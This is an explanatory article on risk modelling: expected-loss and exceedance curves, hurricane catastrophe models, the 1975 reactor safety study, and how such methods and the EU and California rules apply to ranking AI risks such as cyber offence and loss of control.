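# Catastrophe and systemic-risk models and their use in setting priorities among AI risks

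## What risk models measure and what setting priorities requires

A risk model is a structured account of how harm could arise, with estimates of its likelihood and severity. Insurers use risk models to price hurricane cover, nuclear regulators to judge reactor designs, and financial supervisors to identify which banks could bring down others. Researchers have recently begun to build similar tools for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to study cyberattacks carried out with AI, AI help in making biological and other weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Governments and companies have limited money and staff, and they hope these estimates will help them decide which dangers to work on first.

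In this field, "model" can mean either a tool for estimating risk or the AI itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the tool a "risk model" and the AI an "AI model".

### Three questions and a formula

Much of risk analysis starts from a definition that Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick published in 1981. Under this definition, an analyst describes a risk by answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The answers form a list of scenarios (sequences of events leading from a cause to a harm), each with a likelihood and a consequence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) builds on this definition and argues that analysts need both scenarios and probabilities, because probabilities alone give an incomplete account of the risk, and analysts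 can't weigh costs against benefits without them.

They find that published AI risk estimates mostly stop at measures of capability, such as an AI model's score on a hacking test. A score of that kind is an input to a risk model. It leaves open how many attackers will use the AI model, whom they will attack and how much the victims will lose. A working formula shows where those missing quantities belong:

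expected annual harm = frequency × probability of completion × harm

Frequency is the number of times a year the scenario starts. The probability of completion is the share of those starts that get through every later step, and harm is the average damage when they do. Suppose criminals attempt an attack 200 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim an average of $5 million. The expected harm is then $20 million a year. If AI raised each factor by half, the total would more than triple, to $67.5 million. Analysts call such an increase in the number of attacks, their success rate or their damage "uplift".

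Cybersecurity analysts already use a similar formula. The FAIR framework (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which Jackson and colleagues call the most mature attempt to apply insurers' calculations to cyber risk, divides a risk into threat event frequency, vulnerability and loss magnitude. Vulnerability is often the hardest to estimate because it may cover a dozen successive steps. Nuclear engineers calculate this factor for reactor accidents using fault trees and event trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine and how accidents unfold.

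### Why one average is not enough

Take a 10% yearly chance of losing $1 billion and a 0.01% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion. The expected annual loss, which is each possible loss multiplied by its yearly frequency and then summed, is the same for both:

0.10 × $1 billion = $100 million

0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million

The billion-dollar loss has about a 65% chance of happening at least once in ten years, and an insurer or a finance ministry can budget for it. The trillion-dollar loss has about a 0.1% chance of happening in the same period. Whoever carries that risk will almost certainly pay nothing, but if the loss does happen, no ordinary reserve would cover it. Catastrophe modellers therefore also report an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance that losses exceed each amount.

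The estimate for the billion-dollar loss is also easier to check than the one for the trillion-dollar loss. Twenty years of records should contain about two losses of a billion dollars each, enough to cast doubt on an estimate that was ten times too low. But suppose the true chance of the trillion-dollar loss is 0.1% a year, ten times the estimate, so that the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A century with no such loss has a probability of about 90% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one. Such a record would therefore barely help us choose between the two rates, although the choice could move the risk from the bottom of a list to the top.

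Expected losses are harder to estimate when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare extreme events make up much of the total. If losses ten times as large are sixteen times as rare, the worst 1% of events cause nearly half of all the damage. An average taken over a few dozen past events will then usually be too low, because the sample will probably miss those worst events. If losses ten times as large are only ten times as rare, each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the estimate depends on the largest loss the modeller includes.

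### Chance and ignorance

A 10% probability can reflect natural variation (aleatory uncertainty) or lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Long records may show that a river floods at random in about one year out of ten, which is natural variation. With a new kind of disaster, nobody may know whether it is possible at all. Analysts might give a 10% chance that the mechanism works, in which case the disaster will happen this year, and a 90% chance that the disaster will never happen. The probability for the coming year is 10% in both cases, but over ten years the chance of at least one flood rises to 65%, while the chance of the new disaster stays at 10%.

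Research can settle whether the mechanism works, but it cannot remove chance from the weather. Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about AI to lack of knowledge. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often cannot examine the models' internals. Developers themselves have no blueprint of how their systems work, because they produce them by fitting billions of numbers to data rather than by assembling designed parts. A system's behavior in the laboratory is also an uncertain guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

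### Where the numbers come from

When modellers lack records, they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. The organisers typically break a large question into smaller ones and ask for a range as well as a best guess. Some also test the experts on questions with known answers, to see whether the things they call 90% likely turn out true about nine times in ten. A Delphi study is expert elicitation in rounds, in which participants see the group's answers and may revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the method in the 1950s. Participants answer separately, which keeps a senior or talkative member from steering the rest. Agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because people may have just moved towards the middle.

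When experts give ranges, the modeller has to multiply them. A Monte Carlo simulation can do this by drawing a random value for each uncertain input, calculating the result, and repeating the process many thousands of times to produce a distribution of outcomes. Analysts who use FAIR combine their estimates this way. The distribution reflects the experts' uncertainty, but the method cannot correct a range that was wrong.

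Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can also give the wrong answer when the steps depend on each other. Suppose an attack has two steps and one attacker in ten is skilled. A skilled attacker passes each step 80% of the time and an unskilled one 10%. Across all attackers, each step succeeds 17% of the time, so a modeller who treated the steps as independent would multiply 17% by 17% and get 2.9%. The correct figure is 7.3%, because attackers who pass the first step are more likely to be skilled, and therefore more likely to pass the second.

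A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their conditional probabilities, gives the correct figure because it shows that the attacker's skill affects both steps. It also lets the modeller reason backwards from evidence. Once an attacker has passed the first step, for example, the probability that he is skilled rises from 10% to 47%. Jackson and colleagues see the same two advantages for AI, where analysts need to revise their estimates as new test results and incidents arrive. However, large networks are slow to compute, and experts find it hard to estimate the probabilities for each link.

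### Three meanings of "priority"

People who ask which risk should come first may be asking which risk is largest, which one they can reduce most per dollar, or where new evidence would most change a decision. These three questions can have different answers.

| | Expected annual loss | Available safeguard | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | $500 million, well established | $100 million a year, removes a tenth | $0.50 |
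| Risk B | $100 million, well established | $10 million a year, removes half | $5.00 |
| Risk C | $34.5 million: a 90% chance that it is $5 million and a 10% chance that it is $300 million | $40 million a year, removes all of it | $0.86 |

Risk A is the largest, but its safeguard costs twice what it saves. Spending does the most good on Risk B. Risk C is the smallest, and given what is known now, its safeguard is not worth buying. But a study to settle which of the two figures is right would have a one-in-ten chance of showing that the safeguard saves $260 million a year more than it costs. The study is therefore worth up to $26 million for each year its result would guide the decision. A similar study of Risk A or Risk B would not change the decision about either safeguard.

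Each question also requires something different from the risk model. A table of totals is enough to find the largest risk, if the totals are accurate enough that errors do not reverse the order. To find the best use of a dollar, the modeller has to run the model with and without the safeguard, so the model must include the steps that the safeguard affects. Judging the value of evidence requires a full distribution of possible answers, not just an average, and a decision that depends on the answer.

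Published work on AI falls well short of this. Jackson and colleagues observe that most analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still qualitative and offer few ways to assign probabilities to scenarios or compare their importance, which makes them hard to use for choosing safeguards. Touzet and colleagues add that researchers tend to quantify what they can already measure, when they should use the scenarios to decide what to measure.

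### Catastrophic risk, systemic risk and the law

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, however it arises. Systemic risk, as risk researchers use the term, is the risk that failure spreads through connected parts of a system. A dam bursting above a town is a catastrophe even if nothing else fails as a result. The failure of a small bank is systemic if it causes other banks to fail.

European Union law gives "systemic" another meaning. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI companies, lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, taken from the EU's AI Act. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale along the chain of firms that build on and use the model.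 Chain reactions are only a "contributing" characteristic. Four risks count as systemic in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A risk researcher would call several of these catastrophic but would want to know more before calling them systemic.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most explicit official demand for AI risk models so far. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

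Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model the systemic risk using "at least state-of-the-art" methods, building on the risk scenarios they have already written and taking into account the information they have gathered. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, also using "at least state-of-the-art" methods. These estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and the chapter's examples range from the single word "moderate" to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

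The code's glossary defines modelling as "specifying pathways" by which a risk might materialise, which covers only the scenario half of what Touzet and colleagues mean by the word. The latitude in Measure 3.4 matters more for setting priorities, because a company may rate a risk as "moderate", and nobody can multiply that rating, add it up or compare it with another company's "moderate". The code requires companies to use the state of the art, but this does little to narrow their choice, because the glossary explains the phrase only in general terms and Jackson and colleagues report that specialists disagree about what the state of the art is.

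The risk estimate also does not have to determine whether a company releases an AI model. Companies must take their risk analysis into account, but for the four named risks they set the limit of acceptable risk using tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". They may add risk estimates to these tiers.

California has taken the other course and put numbers on harm. The state enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced AI models will "materially contribute to" either of two outcomes:

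- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must come from a single incident in which the AI model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

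These limits exclude many harms. A thousand frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion, but none would count if each was a separate incident. A gang that directed an AI model to carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack also seems to fall outside the definition, because the cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The EU's "cyber offence" category plainly covers such an attack. The Californian definition also has no threshold for probability. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and the law does not require developers to say which.

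California requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

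California's harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion may stand for some time. A yearly state review, first due by 1 January 2027, covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not the thresholds, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In November 2026 a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended state safety standards and mandatory independent testing. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* presents these as proposals for future bills, and none of the proposals it lists would require developers to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

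## Hurricane models: from simulated storms to insured losses

Property insurers have estimated the yearly probability of catastrophes for more than thirty years. Insurance Journal's *30 Years After Hurricane Andrew, Karen Clark Affirmed Her Models* (2022) dates the practice to 1987, when Karen Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) and built a hurricane risk model. Insurers use such tools, called catastrophe models, to set premiums, to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and to show rating agencies that they could pay for a bad year.

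### The five parts

Saleh's *Catastrophe modeling for a resilient future* divides a catastrophe model into an event set, hazard, exposure, vulnerability and a financial module. Saleh works for Moody's, which now owns RMS, one of AIR's oldest competitors.

The event set is a library of simulated storms, which modellers need because the real record is short. Reliable weather records go back only about a century, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), and Clark's review for the Society of Actuaries (2009) gives a long-term average of 1.7 hurricane landfalls a year in the United States, so the record holds fewer than 200 landfalls for the whole Atlantic and Gulf coast. Modellers measure how often past storms formed, where they went and how strong they became, and then draw new storms at random from those patterns. The public STORM data set, which *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based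 parametric insurance* (2026) uses to price a hurricane contract, contains 10,000 years of simulated hurricanes. At 1.7 landfalls a year, it would hold about 17,000 US landfalls.

The simulated years contain no new observations, however, and two programs can generate different storms from much the same historical record. *Learning a Stochastic Differential Equation Model of Tropical Cyclone Intensification* (2026) compared storms from two generators with those observed from 1979 to 2015. The paper's new generator made storms somewhat too strong, and FAST, an open-source program, made them somewhat too weak.

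For each simulated storm, the hazard part calculates the intensity at every location, such as the highest wind speed or water depth. The exposure part lists the insured buildings with their positions, construction and value. Insurers supply this list, so two companies can run the same storms through the same software and get results of very different quality.

The vulnerability function is a curve that gives the share of a building's value lost at each intensity. Suppose a storm brings 130 mph winds to a $400,000 house, and the curve for that type of house gives average damage of 15%, or $60,000. The financial module then applies the policy's terms. With an $8,000 deductible, the insurer pays $52,000. At 150 mph the curve might give 35%, and the insurer would pay $132,000. A 15% increase in wind speed makes the payment two and a half times as large, so a small error in intensity leads to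 a large error in loss.

The financial module needs the spread of damage across houses as well as the average. Suppose the average damage on a street is $8,000 a house, and each policy has an $8,000 deductible. If every house has $8,000 of damage, the insurer pays nothing. If one house in ten has $80,000 of damage and the rest have none, the insurer pays an average of $7,200 a house. The module also has to apply policy terms that limit which damage is covered. When a policy covers wind but excludes flood, the modeller has to separate wind damage from flood damage, even for a house that suffered both.

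Some contracts can be priced without a vulnerability function. The one in *Optimal basis risk weighting* pays out whenever a hurricane of Category 2 or above passes within 50 km of the building, whatever the damage, so the insurer needs only the simulated storms and their wind speeds. The owner carries the risk that the payment won't match the damage.

### Three storms and an exceedance curve

Once the program has calculated an insured loss for every storm, the rest is arithmetic. Imagine a coast that only three storms can hit:

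| Storm | Yearly rate | Insured loss | Rate × loss | Yearly rate of a loss this large or larger | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | $1 billion | $0.10 billion | 0.125 | 8 years |
| Medium | 0.02 | $10 billion | $0.20 billion | 0.025 | 40 years |
| Large | 0.005 | $50 billion | $0.25 billion | 0.005 | 200 years |

The expected annual loss is the sum of the fourth column, $0.55 billion. The large storm accounts for 45% of it, although it occurs only once in 200 years on average. The return period is one divided by the rate in the fifth column. A loss of at least $10 billion occurs about once in 40 years, because both the medium and the large storm can cause one.

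To draw the exceedance curve, put the size of the loss along the bottom and the yearly rate of losses above that size up the side. The line starts at 0.125 and stays flat as far as $1 billion. There it drops to 0.025 and runs flat to $10 billion, drops to 0.005 and runs flat to $50 billion, and then falls to zero. Thousands of storms would turn this staircase into a smooth slope. The area under the line is the expected annual loss:

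(1 × 0.125) + (9 × 0.025) + (40 × 0.005) = $0.55 billion

Reinsurers price slices of this area. A reinsurer that agrees to pay the part of any loss between $10 billion and $50 billion takes on the last slice and will pay an average of $0.2 billion a year. It will pay nothing in about 99.5% of years, but over 50 years it has a 22% chance of paying $40 billion at least once.

Insurers and rating agencies often reduce the curve to a single point, the probable maximum loss (PML), which is the loss at a chosen return period. On this coast the 1-in-100-year loss is $10 billion. But if the large storm really comes once in 100 years, the 1-in-100-year loss is $50 billion and the expected annual loss is $0.80 billion. A realistic event set would produce a smaller jump, but the PML still depends heavily on the rates of storms that almost nobody has seen.

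The curve also treats storms one at a time, but in 2004 four hurricanes struck Florida within six weeks, according to Lockton's *What we learned from Katrina*. Modellers therefore add up the losses within each simulated year and draw a second curve for the yearly totals. In a set of 10,000 simulated years, the 1-in-200-year total is roughly the fiftieth-largest.

### Hurricane Andrew

Before 1992, most insurers did not use catastrophe models. They estimated hurricane losses from their own claims. In The Insurer's *Karen Clark*, Clark recalls that most of the industry tracked premiums rather than the value of the property it insured. Few hurricanes struck in the 1970s and 1980s, while many people were moving to the coast. The costliest hurricane before 1992, Hugo in 1989, cost insurers $4 billion.

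Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on 24 August 1992. Within hours AIR faxed its clients an estimate of $13 billion, and one client bet Clark five pounds that the loss would not pass $6 billion. The final insured loss was $15.5 billion, according to AIR's own history of the event (Churney and Ma, 2012), so AIR's estimate was 16% too low. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) puts the industry's first projections in the mid-single-digit billions, less than half the final figure. Andrew contributed to the insolvency of 11 insurers.

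The result persuaded the industry to buy catastrophe models, but it tested only part of AIR's model. By the time AIR sent its faxes, it knew where the storm had landed and how strong it was. The estimate was therefore a good test of the model's exposure, vulnerability and financial parts, but it did not test its assumptions about how often such storms occur.

Andrew was also far from the worst case. AIR's event set already included Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers more than $40 billion. Three months after the storm, Clark (1992) told actuaries in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew was not a rare event, and that a severe Category 4 hurricane in Long Island and New England could cost well over $20 billion. She later estimated that Andrew would have cost $60 billion if it had struck some 50 miles further north and hit Miami.

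Reinsurers raised prices and cut back coverage in Florida, and the state set up a fund to reinsure insurers there. Investors founded several new reinsurers in Bermuda in 1993, and catastrophe bonds later brought in money from outside the industry. Rating agencies began to require insurers to report estimated catastrophe losses, which made the models' output part of every large property insurer's credit rating.

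### Hurricane Katrina

Insurance Journal (2005) reported that the modelling firms' first estimates for Katrina, which struck New Orleans in August 2005, ranged from $15 billion to $25 billion. On 10 September RMS raised its estimate to as much as $60 billion. Nacif, in *The final blow*, cites the reinsurer Munich Re's figure of $45 billion for the insured loss, about two to three times the first estimates.

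As with Andrew, the firms knew Katrina's track and strength, but this time their models left out much of what caused the damage. Naik (2025), in *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers*, reports that the models overestimated the strength of the levees, understated the exposure of commercial property and did not fully account for storm surge, the sea water that a hurricane pushes ashore. Some did not include surge at all. Simulating more storms would not have helped, because the models would have left out the flood each time a storm reached New Orleans.

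Insurers made the problem worse by relying on a single point of the curve. In Carrier Management (2015), Clark writes that they managed their business by the probable maximum loss (PML) and missed concentrations of property in places that did not affect that figure. For example, if Florida storms cause all of a company's largest losses, its 1-in-100-year loss barely changes when it insures another thousand buildings in New Orleans, so the company doesn't notice the added risk until a storm strikes there.

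Modellers have since added storm surge, but Hurricane Helene exposed a similar gap in 2024. According to a report by the insurance broker Jencap that Naik quotes, traditional models concentrated on the coast and underestimated the potential for severe inland flooding.

### The medium-term hurricane rates

Six weeks after Katrina, RMS brought four hurricane scientists together in a Bermuda hotel room and asked them how many hurricanes would form and reach land between 2006 and 2010 (St. John, 2010, *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*). They gave four different answers, all above the historical average. One of the four, Jim Elsner of Florida State University, later said, "We were just winging it." RMS took the mean of their answers, which raised its estimate of major hurricanes striking the United States from 0.63 a year to 0.90.

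RMS moved away from the long-term average because hurricane activity seems to rise and fall over decades. RMS (2011) argues in a set of slides that a long average will understate the risk in an active period. But the new "medium-term" rates rested on a few hours of discussion, and they raised average yearly losses in RMS's model by about 40% across the country. AIR and a third firm, EQECAT, introduced five-year models with increases of 35% to 40%, although AIR told clients that it considered only its long-term model credible. The rating agency A.M. Best adopted RMS's five-year view for its test of insurers' finances. According to St. John, this left the industry $82 billion short of the capital it needed. State Farm added $1.5 billion to its potential hurricane losses and raised its Florida customers' rates by 47%.

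The next five years were quiet. Clark, who had left AIR and was running a consultancy, compared the models' implied losses with actual losses, and PropertyCasualty360 (2011) published her figures. For 2006 to 2010, the three models implied total insured losses of $60.4 billion (AIR) to $68.2 billion (EQECAT), but the actual total was $15.2 billion.

This is weaker evidence against the medium-term rates than it appears. In her earlier review Clark put the long-term average at about $10 billion a year, so a model without any adjustment would have implied about $50 billion over five years, which would also have been far too high. In the modellers' reply, which PropertyCasualty360 (2011) also carried, David Smith of EQECAT pointed out that the answer depends on the starting year. Losses averaged $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but $15 billion from 2004 to 2010, and the three models gave $12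 billion to $13 billion a year. But his choice of years is no more neutral than Clark's, because the severe seasons of 2004 and 2005 had prompted the firms to raise their rates.

The number of landfalls is a better guide because one expensive storm cannot dominate it. RMS's rates implied at least 11 hurricane landfalls in the five years and the long-term average implied 8.5, but four occurred. If hurricanes arrive independently, exactly four landfalls are about four times as likely at an average of 8.5 as at an average of 11. Someone who thought the two rates equally plausible in 2005 should have given the long-term rate a probability of about 80% by the end of 2010.

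The expert panels may have added less than their results suggested. In 2008 RMS asked seven scientists to rank 39 statistical and climate models by dividing 30 counters among them, and the combined result lowered the rate of major hurricanes from 0.9 to 0.8. Roger Pielke, one of the seven, then ranked the same models with a random number generator and got nearly the same answer. RMS's choice of models had apparently determined most of the result.

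A Florida commission must approve a catastrophe model before insurers may use it to set homeowners' rates. RMS submitted its medium-term model but withdrew it after learning that the reviewers planned to reject it. They objected to how RMS had picked its scientists and to how few it had invited. But the commission could not stop reinsurers from using the model's rates, and Florida insurers passed on the higher cost of reinsurance.

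### What claims data can check

A large hurricane is a severe test of the vulnerability function. Andrew damaged or destroyed more than 125,000 homes, and when insurers share their claims from such a storm, modellers can compare the damage to each type of building with the wind speed at its address. According to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006), RMS used claims from the 2004 and 2005 hurricanes to revise both its vulnerability functions and its allowance for the rise in repair costs when builders and materials run short after a disaster. Clark's present firm, Karen Clark & Company, also refines its models with clients' claims after each storm.

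Claims can also reveal bad exposure data, but only where a storm has struck. Clark told Naik that insurers' information on commercial buildings is still astonishingly poor, twenty years after Katrina. Owners have little reason to correct it, because reporting a higher value probably means a higher premium.

Modelers can also check the frequency of ordinary hurricanes, using a century of landfalls rather than claims. A rate that was wrong by half would show up in that record. A change in the rate is harder to detect, and Clark thinks it might take a couple of decades of landfalls to establish one.

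No comparable check exists for the 1-in-200-year loss. A century without such a loss is only about twice as likely if the average rate is once in 400 years as it is if the rate is once in 100, so even a perfect record of that century would be weak evidence for the lower rate. Yet an insurer that needs capital for such a storm would make very different decisions at the two rates.

Real records are even less helpful, because the coast has changed. AIR calculated in 2012 that Andrew would cost insurers $56.7 billion if it struck again. Naik cites a report by the Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of the reinsurer Swiss Re, which estimates that some early twentieth-century hurricanes would now cost well over $100 billion. Both figures come from simulating old storms hitting modern property, so they depend on risk models and can't independently test those models. A single new event can also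 change the estimates substantially. When American government scientists added Hurricane Harvey to their Texas rainfall data in 2018, their estimate of the 1-in-100-year one-day rainfall around Houston rose by more than three inches (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*).

Clark, who has sold these models for most of her career, concludes that the models can give insurers a range for the 1-in-100-year loss but cannot narrow it. She advises companies to manage their business with a fixed set of storms, so they can see how much they would lose in each storm and where.

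### Simulating weather with generative AI

Modelling firms have begun to simulate events with diffusion models, the kind of AI model that generates images by turning random noise into a picture step by step. The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling* summarises a June 2026 Financial Times report on their use in insurance. The report features Fathom, a British flood-modelling firm owned by Swiss Re. Fathom trained its model on roughly 1,000 years of existing climate simulations and used it to generate tens of thousands more years.

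In the first step, described in *Fast emulation of climate models for precipitation and flood impact modelling* (Marshall, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an AI diffusion model generates European weather one day at a time, conditioning each day on the days before. Each day is a grid of temperature, humidity, wind and pressure, with points about 100 km apart. *Generating extreme floods using multi-millennial high-resolution simulations* (Addor, Hoch and colleagues, 2026) adds a second diffusion model that refines the grid to about 10 km, then feeds the weather into a conventional model of river flow. Fathom (2026) says that it and Swiss Re are building flood event sets that cover 50,000 years. For hurricanes, *Estimation of extreme tropical cyclone risk using AI-weather models* (Rakotoarimanga, Meynadier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar plan to generate thousands of storm seasons.

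The extra years reduce the error due to chance. A simulation of 1,000 years contains about five floods of 1-in-200-year size, so chance can easily make their estimated frequency wrong by 45%. A simulation of 50,000 years contains about 250, which reduces that error to about 6%. But Fathom's AI model was trained on the original thousand years. If the climate simulation makes extreme rain half as common as it should be, an AI model that reproduces it will have the same fault in all 50,000 years, and the estimate will look more precise despite the fault.

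The published checks mostly test how well the generated weather copies the climate model's. Marshall and colleagues found that river statistics from their generated weather were consistent with those from the original climate model. Addor and colleagues also report that their chain of models reproduces the frequency and severity of British floods, which is useful evidence about floods of a size that Britain has already had.

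Verisk, which now owns AIR, uses AI in a narrower role. It starts from a physics-based climate model, uses AI to correct the frequency and intensity of extremes against observations, and then uses generative AI to add local detail. The correction addresses errors that an AI trained only to copy the climate model would inherit, but there are few observations of the rarest events to correct against.

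Generative AI can also produce storms that could not happen. "You can hallucinate some absolute slop using these techniques," Fathom's scientific director Oliver Wing told the Financial Times. *Geospatial Diffusion-based Evolution Synthesis (GeoDES) for Storm-Centered Weather Augmentation* (2026) reports an example from the 89 most extreme North Atlantic storms in its test set. An off-the-shelf generative model came close to the real storms' wind speeds, but its storms had 36 times the natural amount of fine-scale energy, a fault that a check of peak wind alone would have missed.

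A generator may produce physically plausible storms in the wrong proportions. Tsao and colleagues built a generator of rainstorms for south-east Texas and found that its storms tended to be longer and wetter than real ones. They therefore treat the generated storms as scenarios rather than extra years of record, and warn that the storms' frequency and size must be calibrated before they are used to estimate return periods. In the three-storm coast example, a generator could supply a realistic $50 billion storm, but the modeller would still have to decide whether its rate was 0.005 or 0.01.

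### Which models insurers buy

Insurers have an incentive to choose a catastrophe model for its low loss estimate as well as its accuracy, because a lower estimate lets them hold less capital, charge less and write more policies. One modeller told the Financial Times that insurers "will generally purchase the model that allows them to do more business", but this is one unnamed person's opinion, given without figures on what insurers buy.

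After Katrina, much of the market favored higher loss estimates. Reinsurers and insurers began raising theirs by 30% to 40% six months before RMS finished its medium-term model. When RMS later lowered the hurricane rate, many underwriters ignored the change, according to a broker quoted by St. John. Reinsurers could pass a high estimate on to insurers as a higher price, whereas an underwriter competing for policyholders has more to gain from a low estimate.

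An insurer that chooses the lower estimate will rarely suffer for it when claims come in. Suppose a model estimates that a loss will occur once in 200 years, but it actually occurs once in 100. An insurer that relies on that model still has an 82% chance of going 20 years without the loss, and throughout that time it can undercut competitors who use a more accurate model.

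## The 1975 reactor study: accident odds from component failures

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate the risk of a serious reactor accident. American nuclear engineers had no accident record comparable to the century of landfalls available to hurricane modellers. Even by 1975, the country's commercial water-cooled reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and none had melted its fuel. The engineers therefore estimated how often pumps, valves, pipes and operators fail, and calculated how often those failures would combine into an accident.

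The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, in 1975 and published it that year. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed a team of 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. The NRC describes the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the probability and consequences of accidents.

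Before the 1975 study, the government relied on opinion for accident probabilities. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that a 1957 study estimated the worst accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, arrived at a probability of around one in a million per reactor-year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

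### Forwards from a broken pipe

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive fragments in the fuel go on decaying. If a large pipe breaks, the cooling water flashes to steam and escapes, and the fuel will melt unless an emergency system supplies more water. An event tree starts from the break and splits at each safety system into one branch for success and one for failure.

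Suppose such a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The first split is whether the emergency cooling works. If it fails once in 2,000 attempts, the core melts once in 2 million reactor-years. The second split is whether the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, holds long enough for most of the radioactive material to settle inside. If it fails early in one melt out of ten, a large release occurs once in 20 million reactor-years. Each path through the tree has its own frequency and amount of radioactivity released.

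A realistic event tree also includes a branch for whether the plant has electricity. This branch comes early because a power failure can stop both the emergency pumps and the sprays that wash radioactivity out of the containment air. Rasmussen's team had planned to rely mainly on fault trees, the second kind of diagram, but found them poorly suited to sequences in which safety systems affect one another, so it used event trees to define thousands of possible accident paths.

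### Backwards from lost cooling

The event tree needs a failure probability for the emergency cooling, and too few such systems had failed for anyone to measure it. A fault tree starts from the failure and works back to its causes. Suppose all the emergency water passes through one valve, and either of two pumps can supply enough. No water reaches the core if any of these things happens:

- the valve sticks shut (0.0002)
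- an operator wrongly switches the system off (0.0002)
- both pumps fail (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001)

Any one of the three causes is sufficient, so the analyst joins them with an "or" gate and adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are this small. The third cause requires two failures, so the analyst joins those with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities. The total for the three causes is 0.0005, the figure in the event tree.

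Earlier calculations of this kind had produced failure rates so low that they contradicted common experience. Rasmussen's team reports that its estimates closely matched the records of whole-system failures, where these existed. That is good evidence for the fault trees of individual systems, but it doesn't test the estimated odds of the long chains of failures that lead to a melted core.

### Two pumps and one cause

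Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the pumps fail independently. In practice one flood could drown both of them, or one technician could set both wrongly on the same afternoon. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both pumps, the calculation becomes:

shared cause: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

separate causes: 0.0095 × 0.0095 = about 0.0001

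both pumps fail: about 0.0006

This is six times the independent figure. It doubles the failure probability of the whole cooling system to 0.001, which doubles the frequency of both kinds of core melt in the event tree.

Adding more pumps helps less when a single cause can disable them all. If failures were independent, three identical pumps would all fail in one start in a million, but a shared cause would keep the rate at one in 2,000. The 5% share is also hard to measure, because a plant that tested its pumps every month would wait 167 years on average to see a shared failure.

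Rasmussen's team called common-cause failure the most uncertain part of its work. The team believed it had ruled out the vast majority of possible interactions as insignificant and examined the rest. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, and operators used pumps meant for other purposes to keep its core covered with water.

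### The study's figures

The team analysed two plants, Surry 1 in Virginia and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be operating by about 1980. It estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 a year across all 100 reactors. It then estimated the harm using 140,000 combinations of possible releases, weather records and census data.

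| Deaths soon after the accident | Yearly probability for one reactor |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
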